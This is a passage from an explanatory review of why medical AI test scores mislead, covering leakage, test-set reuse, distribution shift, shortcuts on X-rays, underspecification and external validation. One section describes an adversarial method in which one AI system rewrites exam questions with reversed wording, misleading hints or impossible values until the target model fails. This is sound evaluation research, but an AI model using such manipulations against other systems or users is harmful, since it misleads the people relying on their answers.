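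*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers documenting errors in 17 fields. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 studies. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 studies and found that only two met all three of its conditions for credible results.

The effect of having the same patients in the training and test sets varies a great deal. In *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype*, a lung cancer study, 14% of patients were in both sets. Retraining and testing with no shared patients lowered the AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.89. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients in the training set, and removing those notes did not lower the scores.

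Leakage between training and test sets can mislead developers about which design is better, even when it has little effect on accuracy. *MalariaNet* (Hou, He et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of split on 27,558 blood cells from about 200 slides. Keeping each slide's cells in the same set reduced the detector's accuracy from 97.1% to 95.6%. This drop was no larger than the normal variation between training runs, although accuracy fell for all eight networks tested. Under the leaky split, one variant of the detector seemed to do 7 points better than the original on images from another site. Without the leak, its advantage was 1.8 points, well within the noise.

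Some researchers defend the overlap. *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, a covid-19 study, treated separate hospital visits as independent. It lists this as a limitation but adds that in practice models are used on the same patients again. That defense is reasonable for a hospital that uses a model on its own returning patients, but the overlap doesn't help anyone estimate performance on new patients, or on any patients at a hospital that supplied no training data.

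### Using the test set more than once

The 6.4-point bound for 100 models applies only if developers choose all the models before testing any of them. If they adjust a model in response to its test score, they lose that guarantee. For this reason, the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says the test set should ideally stay in a "vault" until the end.

In theory, reusing a test set can make its scores far less reliable. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases in which k models are tested on the same n examples. If the models are chosen in advance, the possible gap between measured and true error grows roughly with √(log k / n). If developers adapt the models to earlier scores, the gap can grow with √(k / n), which increases much faster with k.

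In an extreme example, 100 models guess at random on 1,000 test images, half of which show disease. The developers keep every model that scores above 50%, reverse the answers of every model that scores below it, and let all 100 vote on each image. Each model now scores about 51.3% on these images, and voting combines their small advantages. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set, or almost 80% if there are 1,000 models, but it still scores only 50% on other images.

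Developers can reduce this risk without collecting new data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to reuse a held-out set safely by adding a little random noise to the reported results, which makes it harder to tune a model to the quirks of individual test cases.

### Does reuse matter in practice?

On large public benchmarks, reusing the same test set has done much less harm than it could in theory. After researchers had tested models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 photographs for almost a decade, another team built new test sets by following the original procedures. Mania and colleagues report that the models that did best on the old photographs also did best on the new ones.

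Accuracy fell by 3–15% on new photographs for CIFAR-10 and 11–14% for ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new photographs, not to overuse of the old ones. This is reassuring about reusing test data but not about moving models between hospitals, because accuracy fell even though the teams collecting the new photographs were trying to reproduce the original data.

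*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model. Contestants see their scores on a public part of the test set during the contest, but a private part decides the winner. Overfitting to the public part would make their private scores clearly lower. In the contests scored on accuracy, the gap was typically under one point, even for the leading entries.

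Models tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the risk that one of many tested models scores well by luck. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that on 85% of images, both were right or both were wrong. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. Testing 100 similar models therefore gives far fewer than 100 separate chances for one to score well by luck. A large test set also helps. Even under the standard bound, developers can test more than 257,000 models chosen in advance on ImageNet's 50,000 test images and still know each one's accuracy to within a percentage point.

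Few medical test sets are anywhere near that size. Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models to measure how much test scores rise when developers choose a model's settings on the test set instead of a separate validation set. In each run they tried 30 random combinations of settings. The increase tended to be larger on the smaller datasets, though the datasets also involved different tasks.

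| Dataset | Examples available for all the splits | Average gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE (text) | 2,767 | 1.3–2.8 |
| MNIST-1D (simulated signals) | 4,000 | 0.7–1.6 |
| MRPC (text) | 4,076 | 1.0–1.6 |
| CoLA (text) | 9,594 | 0.2–0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 60,000 | 0.1–0.2 |

Contests with small test sets have produced unreliable scores. Among the outliers that Roelofs and colleagues found, one contest had a public test set of 90 cases, and another had a full test set of about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes a contest in which the team ranked first on the public part, with a perfect AUROC of 1.0, finished last on the private part with 0.52, barely better than chance. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* reports that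 in a contest with a public test set of 198 patients, one contestant worked out every patient's diagnosis from tiny changes in the reported score.

Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined eight medical-imaging contests on Kaggle. In five, the winner's lead over an entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the typical difference between a model's scores on the public and private test data. In a sixth, entries had overfitted the public test data by more than the winner's lead. The winner was clearly better in only two contests.

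The reassuring evidence also concerns rankings more than scores. Fregonara and colleagues found that when developers tuned every model on the test set, all the scores rose by similar amounts and the order barely changed. But a performance gate depends on the score, so a two-point gain can turn a fail into a pass. The clinicians in a human-level comparison also aren't tuned on the test cases. The closest parallel in the experiment is the comparison in which only one model was tuned on the test set, and there 18 of the 40 models overtook a model that had previously scored higher.

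Reusing a test set is probably a minor problem if it has several thousand independent patients, but with only a few hundred, reuse could account for a model's entire lead over the clinicians it was compared with.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Even a large, independent test set that developers use only once measures performance just for the source it came from. Most medical test sets cover one or a few hospitals over a limited period. If live data differ from the test data, the Hoeffding bound still holds for the original source but does not apply to the live data.

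Let X be the inputs, such as an image or a set of blood results, and Y the outcome. P(X, Y) is the probability of each combination of the two. It can be split in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(Y | X), which a risk model tries to estimate, is the probability that a patient with given inputs has the disease. P(X | Y) is the distribution of inputs among patients with the disease, or among those without it. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) uses these distributions to define three kinds of shift.

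| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Measures at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y \| X) | Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and AUROC; calibration too if the model knows little about the new patients |
| Label shift | P(Y), the outcome rate | P(X \| Y) | Calibration and positive predictive value |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X), the relation between inputs and outcome | Possibly P(X) | All of them |

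Guan and colleagues illustrate **covariate shift** with a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with no change in how doctors diagnose the disease. If the model had learned the correct risk at every age, its predictions would stay calibrated, but its AUROC could still fall. When the risk of death rises steadily with age, patients aged 20 to 90 are fairly easy to rank by risk, but patients aged 30 to 40 are hard to rank because their risks are almost the same. In practice, the model will have seen few young patients, so the risks it predicts for them may also be wrong.

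A new scanner changes the inputs, and it may also change P(Y | X), because the same shade of grey may now correspond to a different kind of tissue.

**Label shift.** Suppose a model moves from a hospital where 10% of patients develop sepsis to one where 20% do. If patients with sepsis look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the model's sensitivity, specificity and AUROC don't change, but its predicted risks are too low. The odds of sepsis were 1 to 9 and are now 1 to 4, so every patient's predicted odds should be 2.25 times as high. A predicted risk of 10% should be 20%, and a predicted risk of 30% should be 49%.

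In the calibration equation given earlier, this corresponds to a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.81. A hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can correct the error with one adjustment and no retraining. But in practice, changes in prevalence often come with other changes. Higher prevalence alone would have made the coronary artery model underestimate risks in Innsbruck, yet the model overestimated them.

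**Concept shift.** Guan and colleagues point out that the same patient can receive a different label when new guidelines change the definition of a disease. A change in hospital routine can have a similar effect. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis. A model may learn to treat the mere presence of a lactate result as a warning sign. If the hospital then adds lactate to its standard blood panel, almost every patient will have a result, and its presence will no longer indicate that a doctor suspected sepsis. Kopanitsa cites evidence that changes in which tests doctors order can affect predictions even when the patients stay much the same.

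Concept shift can damage ranking as well as calibration. It can be hard to detect because the inputs may look the same as before, so someone has to compare the predictions with new outcomes.

The three kinds often occur together. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. Both the event rate and the relation between the inputs and the outcome changed. The models' predicted risks became less accurate, but a gate based only on AUROC would not have detected this because the models still ranked patients about as well as before.

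### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the development data without being a sign of the disease. Varoquaux and Cheplygina give the example of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show a drain. Photographs of skin lesions have a similar problem because dermatologists sometimes draw marks beside lesions that concern them.

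Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on the training images, and any feature that correlates with the label can help. A drain is a bright, sharp tube, while a small pneumothorax is a faint line, so a network may well learn to detect the drain instead.

Suppose 80% of the pneumothorax images in a hospital's archive show a drain, and 1% of the other images do. A model that detects only drains would have 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity on test images from that archive. These scores would be correct, and a larger test set would only confirm them more precisely. Keeping the training and test patients separate or using the test set only once would make no difference. Yet the model would miss every patient who needs it, because a patient whose pneumothorax hasn't been found doesn't have a drain yet.

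This model would have trouble even at the hospital that supplied its data, because the archive shows patients after treatment and the model must identify them before treatment. Other shortcuts fail only when the model is used at a different hospital. *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a model that links a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays and could miss the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

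A shortcut is a property of the model, while a shift is a change in the data. If hospitals changed how they mark their X-rays, the change would not harm a model that ignored the markings. A shortcut may work for years if nothing disturbs it, so some developers see no reason to remove one that improves predictions. But developers usually don't know the shortcut is there, so they can't tell which changes would break it.

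Matching a radiologist's test score doesn't guarantee that a model will match the radiologist on live data. Both may find 80% of the pneumothoraces in the archive, but the radiologist finds them by looking at the lung, while the model may rely on other features of the images that are less common in live data.

### Underspecification

A model that uses no shortcuts can still fail outside the test data. One reason is underspecification, where many models score equally well on the test data but behave differently on other data. Their test scores therefore give no basis for choosing between them.

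Suppose that melanomas in one hospital's photographs differ from harmless moles in both colour and outline, and that either sign alone would classify 95% of the images correctly. Training could produce a model that relies mostly on colour, mostly on outline, or on some mixture of the two. Both are genuine signs of disease. Which the model relies on may depend on its random initial weights.

A clinic whose camera makes everything slightly redder then adopts the model. The outline model still gets about 95% right, but the colour model might get 80%. The developers could not have chosen between them by testing on the first hospital's photographs, because the two models are equally good on those photographs. Even an unlimited supply of test images from that hospital would show a tie. This differs from sampling error, where two models look equal only because the test is too small to separate them.

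Underspecification also differs from the shortcut argument, in which every model that scores well might use the same misleading feature. With underspecification, the developers could have chosen at least one model that would have worked. To find it, they need something beyond the original test score, such as photographs from other cameras or a medical reason to prefer models that use outline.

In public benchmarks, the best models on the old photographs were also the best on the new ones, but those results are averages over whole test sets and can hide failures on part of the data. Jarvis reports that MIT researchers found that the best model on average at one hospital could be the worst for a large share of patients at another. The tendency of models to agree on a test set also does little to ease this worry, because the colour and outline models would agree on most of the first hospital's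 photographs too.

### How a model changes its own data

When people act on a model's output, the model can also change the data it later receives. Kopanitsa notes that clinicians' responses to a model's alerts can alter both the inputs and the outcomes.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, half of whom will become seriously ill without treatment. In a test on old records, 50 of the 100 alarms would be correct, a positive predictive value of 50%. In use, doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents serious illness in 30 of the 50 who would have developed it. Only 20 flagged patients become seriously ill, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20%. Anyone who monitors the model by counting correct alarms could wrongly conclude that it has got much worse, when the drop is due to successful treatment.

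The model has caused a concept shift. Patients with the same inputs now have a lower chance of the outcome, because those inputs trigger an alert that leads to treatment. If developers retrain the model on the new records, it will estimate these patients' risk at 20%. If the alarm threshold is 30%, the new model will not flag them. Doctors who rely on the alerts may then stop treating them early, and the proportion who become seriously ill will return to half.

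Acting on a model's predictions can also raise its measured accuracy while harming patients. If a model predicts that a patient will almost certainly die and doctors stop intensive treatment as a result, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction, even if treatment would have worked.

Inputs change as well. An alert may prompt doctors to order more blood tests or check vital signs more often, so flagged patients have fuller records than those used to train the model. Labels can also become incomplete. If only flagged patients have a biopsy, doctors don't learn whether most of the others have the disease, so missed cases stay hidden.

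Tests on stored records can't show any of this, because no doctor was responding to the model when the hospital collected the records. A silent run can't either, because the doctors never see the output.

### What more data from the same source would cure

More data from the original hospital would largely fix sampling error and overfitting if it came from new patients, but extra images of the same patients would add little. Data from new patients could also replace a test set that developers had reused so often that its scores were no longer reliable.

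Preventing leakage requires a proper split, even with a larger dataset. In the experiments by Yagis and colleagues, the gain from shuffling slices tended to be smaller with 200 people than with 34, but it was still more than 25 points. Collecting more data at the original hospital can partly address covariate shift, but not the other shifts. If the hospital sees a few young patients each year, collecting data for longer would eventually give the model enough of them to learn from, but it would never supply images from a scanner the hospital doesn't own.

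Label shift and concept shift would remain, because the extra data would have the old outcome rate and the old relation between inputs and outcome. Shortcuts would remain because the new X-rays would show the same drains and markings, and underspecification would remain because the tied models would stay tied. Feedback could get worse, because the longer a model is in use, the more of the hospital's new records it has influenced.

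## Experiments that change the data or the setting

Researchers can test whether shortcuts and underspecification cause failures by changing one thing about the data or the setting, keeping the rest the same, and scoring the model again. If the score changes by more than chance would explain, the change in the data or setting caused it. The best-known experiments on medical images date from 2018 to 2020. Experiments on language models are newer, but developers have already replaced some of the models tested.

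### Pneumonia and the source of the X-ray

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, rebuilt CheXNet, a neural network that its developers had reported could detect pneumonia as well as radiologists. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. A version trained on NIH images had an AUROC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 on Mount Sinai patients. A version trained on Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on NIH patients. Neither version did significantly worse on the Indiana images, but only 39 of those showed pneumonia, too few to reveal a modest drop.

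A version trained on both the NIH's and Mount Sinai's images scored 0.931 on a mixed test set from the two, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The mixed score was higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. A network that can identify an image's source can rank almost every Mount Sinai patient above almost every NIH patient and usually be right. Ranking patients by source alone scored 0.861. On images from Indiana, where distinguishing between the two sources didn't help, the combined version scored 0.815.

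Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify where an image came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the tokens would probably not have made the source much harder to identify. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

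Another network correctly identified which Mount Sinai department had taken each portable X-ray in a test set of 6,254 images. The wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use differences between the machines to help predict pneumonia.

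These results show that a network can recognise the source, but not that the pneumonia model relied on it. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on new patients from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
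|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two hospitals differed in prevalence, the better the model did on the internal test. In the most unequal groups, a rule that used only the hospital would score about 0.76, compared with 0.5 in the balanced group. This is strong evidence that the difference in prevalence inflated the internal score. There is weaker evidence that the difference made the model worse elsewhere. All four unequal groups produced lower scores in Indiana than the balanced group did, but the confidence intervals overlap because Indiana had only 39 cases.

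The natural difference between the hospitals also had more than one cause. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to go to the radiology department, and the software that labelled their images counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A model can exploit a difference in labelling as easily as a difference in illness.

### Covid-19 and the marker in the corner

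Early in the pandemic, several teams trained covid-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks the same way. Their 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and their 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

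Networks trained on the Spanish images also performed worse when tested on the other set, although the Spanish images came from one region and one research team had published them. DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Performance fell as much with simpler networks, and with the original networks when the team relabelled the Spanish images to count covid-19 only if a radiologist had seen signs of it.

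The team then swapped the left-or-right markers on a positive and a negative X-ray. These markers looked different in the two sources. The swap multiplied the model's odds of covid-19 for the negative image by about a million (a log-odds increase of 13.85) and divided the odds for the positive image by about 280. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. In another edit, moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture multiplied the odds by about 700.

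These edits left the lungs unchanged, so they are direct evidence that the model used the marker and the patient's position. But the figures come from individual images and don't measure how many diagnoses depended on the marker or the position.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that external validation can fail to reveal a shortcut. Networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or back, about as well in the second set of images as in the first. If covid-19 is more common in men at both hospitals, a model that relies partly on sex will keep some of its score at the second hospital. They concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

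### Attempts to remove shortcuts

One fix is to train the model so that it cannot use a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), which shares three authors with the covid-19 study, did this for the direction of the X-ray beam. Staff often X-ray very ill patients from the front because they can't stand, so the direction is a clue to how ill someone is. In adversarial training, a second network learns to recover the unwanted information from the first, and the first learns to do its task without revealing it. The resulting pneumonia model did better than a standard model on images from another hospital.

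Another approach is to look for shortcuts in the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks designed to detect only one irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a 2025 tool that checks large X-ray collections and suggests which images a person should review.

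Each of these repairs works best on a shortcut someone has already thought of. For example, a check for sharpness might have missed Mount Sinai's reversed emergency images.

### Copies that differ only in their random start

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that varied the model rather than the data. The researchers trained ten models for diabetic retinopathy that had the same design and training images and differed only in the random numbers used to initialise the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were close together on 3,712 ordinary test images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. The smaller sample was unlikely to be the reason for the greater variation (p = 0.007).

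Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the fifth. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with ten copies of a model that classifies skin conditions, and compared accuracy across skin types. This evidence is weaker, because the copies' accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain for only one of the four skin types analysed (p = 0.03, 798 images). One such result in four comparisons would not be very surprising by chance alone, and the researchers called the analysis exploratory.

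A larger experiment on everyday photographs supports the retinal result. Fifty copies of one network averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

### Exam questions without the options

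The answer options in a multiple-choice exam can give language models clues, much as markers on X-rays can for image models. *From Small to Large* (November 2026) gave twelve models 2,576 medical exam questions twice, once with the answer options and once without. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model did significantly worse. Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model from 2026, lost 35 points. The options also made the gap between small and large models look smaller than it was, which matters if a performance gate relies on such an exam.

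Part of the fall comes from the loss of lucky guesses. A model that can answer 50.9% of the questions without options, and guesses the rest from four options, will score about 63%, so guessing could account for about 12 of the 31 points. The other 19 presumably come from using the options to recognise the right answer or rule out wrong ones. Human candidates can do this too, but doctors don't have a list of options when they see patients.

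Removing the answer options can also make a question unclear. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), human reviewers checked answers to exam questions that the researchers had made open-ended. In 20 cases the model had answered a reasonable alternative reading of the question, and in another 12 the question no longer made clear how much detail the answer needed. But some of the errors were real, including 14 answers with medical terms that don't exist. The language models used as graders often accepted answers with bad details if they included the expected answer, so automatic grading may hide some of the harm.

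### Questions that adapt to the model

In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) had one AI system search for changes that would make another fail. They tested 16 models on MedQA, the licensing-style exam, and the median score was 86%. Telling the models that more than one option could be correct reduced the median to 80%. Four models still scored above 90%, but three others lost more than 35%.

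For each model, the team then took 100 questions that it had answered correctly. The attacking system could alter a question in six ways:

- replace the right option with a statement such as "none of the options are correct";
- reverse the question, for example by asking which drug is not the best choice;
- add more wrong options that look plausible;
- add an irrelevant story, such as the illness of a relative or pet;
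- add a misleading hint, such as a remark that colleagues favour a wrong answer;
- insert an impossible value, such as a body temperature of 48°C, along with an option saying that the text contains false information.

It had up to five rounds, saw the model's earlier answers, and stopped as soon as the model got something wrong. On average, the models failed on 94% of the questions. The most robust, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69%.

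The 94% overstates how often a model gets a reworded question wrong, because it includes any question failed in at least one round. A model with a 40% chance of failing each round, independently of the others, would fail at least once in five rounds 92% of the time. The team had also kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, so its score could only fall. Reversing the question, the most damaging single change, caused a wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two physicians reviewed a sample and judged 96% of the reversed questions valid, but only 86% of those with added options.

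The team ran a second test that avoids some of these problems. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, with only one alteration per case. In 76% of cases on average, the six best models then failed a scoring criterion they had previously met. However, the attacking system aimed each alteration at that criterion, and a few answers would probably have changed anyway because language models' answers vary somewhat from run to run.

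The newest of the 16 models dates from June 2025, although the study appeared in *Nature Health* in July 2026, according to MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), an article from the first authors' research centre in Munich. Researchers have since tried other manipulations on newer models. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and varies how firmly a simulated patient believes in a diagnosis. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same description of headache, blurred vision and nausea, and changed only the patient's demographic details. It reports that the diagnosis and the urgency varied with gender. Because it used a single set of symptoms, it can't show how widespread the problem is, but newer models can clearly still be affected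 by such changes.

### The same chatbots with and without the public

A team led from the University of Oxford tested how well chatbots work when members of the public use them for medical advice. The researchers and a group of doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, ranging from a cold to bleeding on the brain. They randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Each participant had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. The figures below come from Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) and *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* by heise, a German technology outlet.

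| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | About 43% |

The randomised comparison is between the bottom two rows. People with a chatbot were worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing what to do. Because assignment was random, differences between the people in the groups are unlikely to explain these results.

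Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the comparison with the top row was somewhat misleading, because people with experience of language models had probably written the prompts for the chatbots-alone test. That is a fair description of the experiment, but *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) points out that someone organises the facts for the model in benchmark tests too.

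In the chat logs, the chatbots named at least one correct condition in 65–73% of the conversations. That is about 22 to 30 points below the original 94.9%, a loss caused by what users typed and how the chatbots responded. At least another 30 points were lost when participants didn't adopt a correct answer that a chatbot had mentioned. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that the chatbots often mixed good advice with bad, and users struggled to tell them apart. A more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix this second loss, which depends as much on how the model presents its answer as on what it knows.

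Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two participants given the same brain haemorrhage scenario reported a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described a sudden "worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room. The other called the headache "terrible", and GPT-4o suggested resting in a dark room. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, lead author Andrew Bean says chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do, and not leave users to work out what matters.

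All three chatbots are now old. OpenAI told the newspaper that its current models are much better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. That could well reduce the first loss, but OpenAI's figures don't measure whether members of the public make better decisions with the models. The Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time.

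### Do artificial changes exaggerate the problem?

The usual objection to these experiments is that they make changes patients would not, such as reversing an exam question or swapping the marker on an X-ray. Ethan Goh of Stanford raised a milder objection to the Oxford study, that its participants were acting out someone else's illness and might have described their own differently.

A dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how much an artificial test format can affect results. OpenAI launched the consumer service in January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* soon reported that the service underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that test, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, gave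 five newer general-purpose models a description of a severe asthma attack, 25 times with the four-letter choice and 25 times without it.

| Model | Correct when choosing a letter | Correct in its own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 each | 25 of 25 each |

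For three of the models, the format produced almost all the failures in this case. This doesn't show that the models are generally safer than the test suggested, because when Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the original study's prompts and removed the constraints step by step, some models improved and others got worse, depending on the case. They also couldn't test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia, and they used language models to grade the free-text answers. Their experiment is good evidence against treating 51.6% as the failure rate in use, but it doesn't provide a better figure.

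The objection is also much weaker for changes that happen in ordinary practice. Hospitals buy new cameras, and a radiology department may well change its markers. Patients mention a relative's heart attack while describing a rash, and they tell their story in whatever order it occurs to them. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) shuffled the evidence in triage cases or held back the patient's main complaint, and reported that models fixed on that complaint and made poor use of later evidence.

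Pan and colleagues also tested ordinary variation in patients' wording. In 415 clinical questions, they had the attacking system rewrite the patient's words in another style or language, such as limited English or extreme politeness, while keeping the medical facts the same. The models changed their recommendation about 24% of the time. Changing the patient's emotional tone had a similar effect. To reduce random variation, the team asked each question five times and used the majority answer. But the attacking system chose the style it rated most likely to change the answer, so an average patient's wording would probably cause fewer changes.

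### From a mechanism to a failure rate

An experiment of this kind can establish that a model relies on a marker, a list of options or a careful user. How much harm that does in care also depends on how often the relevant condition occurs there:

extra errors per 100 patients = patients affected per 100 × extra error rate among those affected

Suppose an experiment finds that an irrelevant remark makes a chatbot's advice wrong in 40% of cases where it would otherwise have been right. If 5 in 100 patients make such a remark, the chatbot will give bad advice to about two more patients in every 100. If half of them do, it will give bad advice to about 20 more. The experiment measures only the 40%, not how often patients make such remarks, and even the 40% may be too high if the researchers chose the most damaging remarks they could find.

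The multiplication can also mislead if the affected patients differ from the rest. A model that uses portable X-ray machines as a clue may make few extra mistakes overall, but those mistakes would mainly affect people with pneumonia whose X-rays came from another kind of machine. The multiplication also leaves out what happens after an error. A radiologist may catch it, or a worried patient may ignore the chatbot and call a doctor.

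A hospital can estimate how often a known weakness will come up, for example by counting how many of its retinal photographs come from a camera the model has never seen. It can't do this for a weakness nobody has noticed, as at Mount Sinai, where the reversed images had been in the archive all along.

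## Tests on stored data from other hospitals

External validation can expose a weakness that nobody has thought to look for. It measures the combined effect of all the differences between two hospitals, so unlike a controlled experiment, it doesn't show which difference caused a fall in the score.

### How far scores fall

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, collected 83 studies published between January 2015 and April 2021. The studies covered 86 deep-learning algorithms that diagnose disease from images, and 70 of the algorithms (81%) did worse on outside data. The percentages in AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, an article on a radiology news site, correspond to these numbers:

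| Change in AUROC on outside data | Algorithms |
|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1 |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3 |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 40 |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 21 |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 21 |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why the scores of 42 algorithms fell by at least 0.05 while only four rose by that much. The outside datasets were much smaller than the development datasets, so chance would have moved many scores, but it would have raised them about as often as it lowered them. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with larger falls and found none, so a hospital reading one of these studies would have had little basis for guessing whether the model's score would barely change or fall by 0.10.

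*Radiology artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Judge and colleagues, 2022), a review known as RAISE, covered 535 studies from 2015 to 2019. Only 169 used outside data, and 77 reported directly comparable results. Performance fell by 6% on average, but the results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies, the fall was 10% or less. The average is only a rough guide because the studies used different measures. Some reported AUROC or accuracy, and others reported how well the model's outline of an organ or tumour overlapped with an expert's.

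Those reviews cover older models. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) searched for CT and MRI studies from 2022 to mid-2025 and found six that met its criteria. In the four that reported an AUROC for both internal and external data, the AUROC was 0.01 to 0.04 lower on external data, with a median drop of about 0.03.

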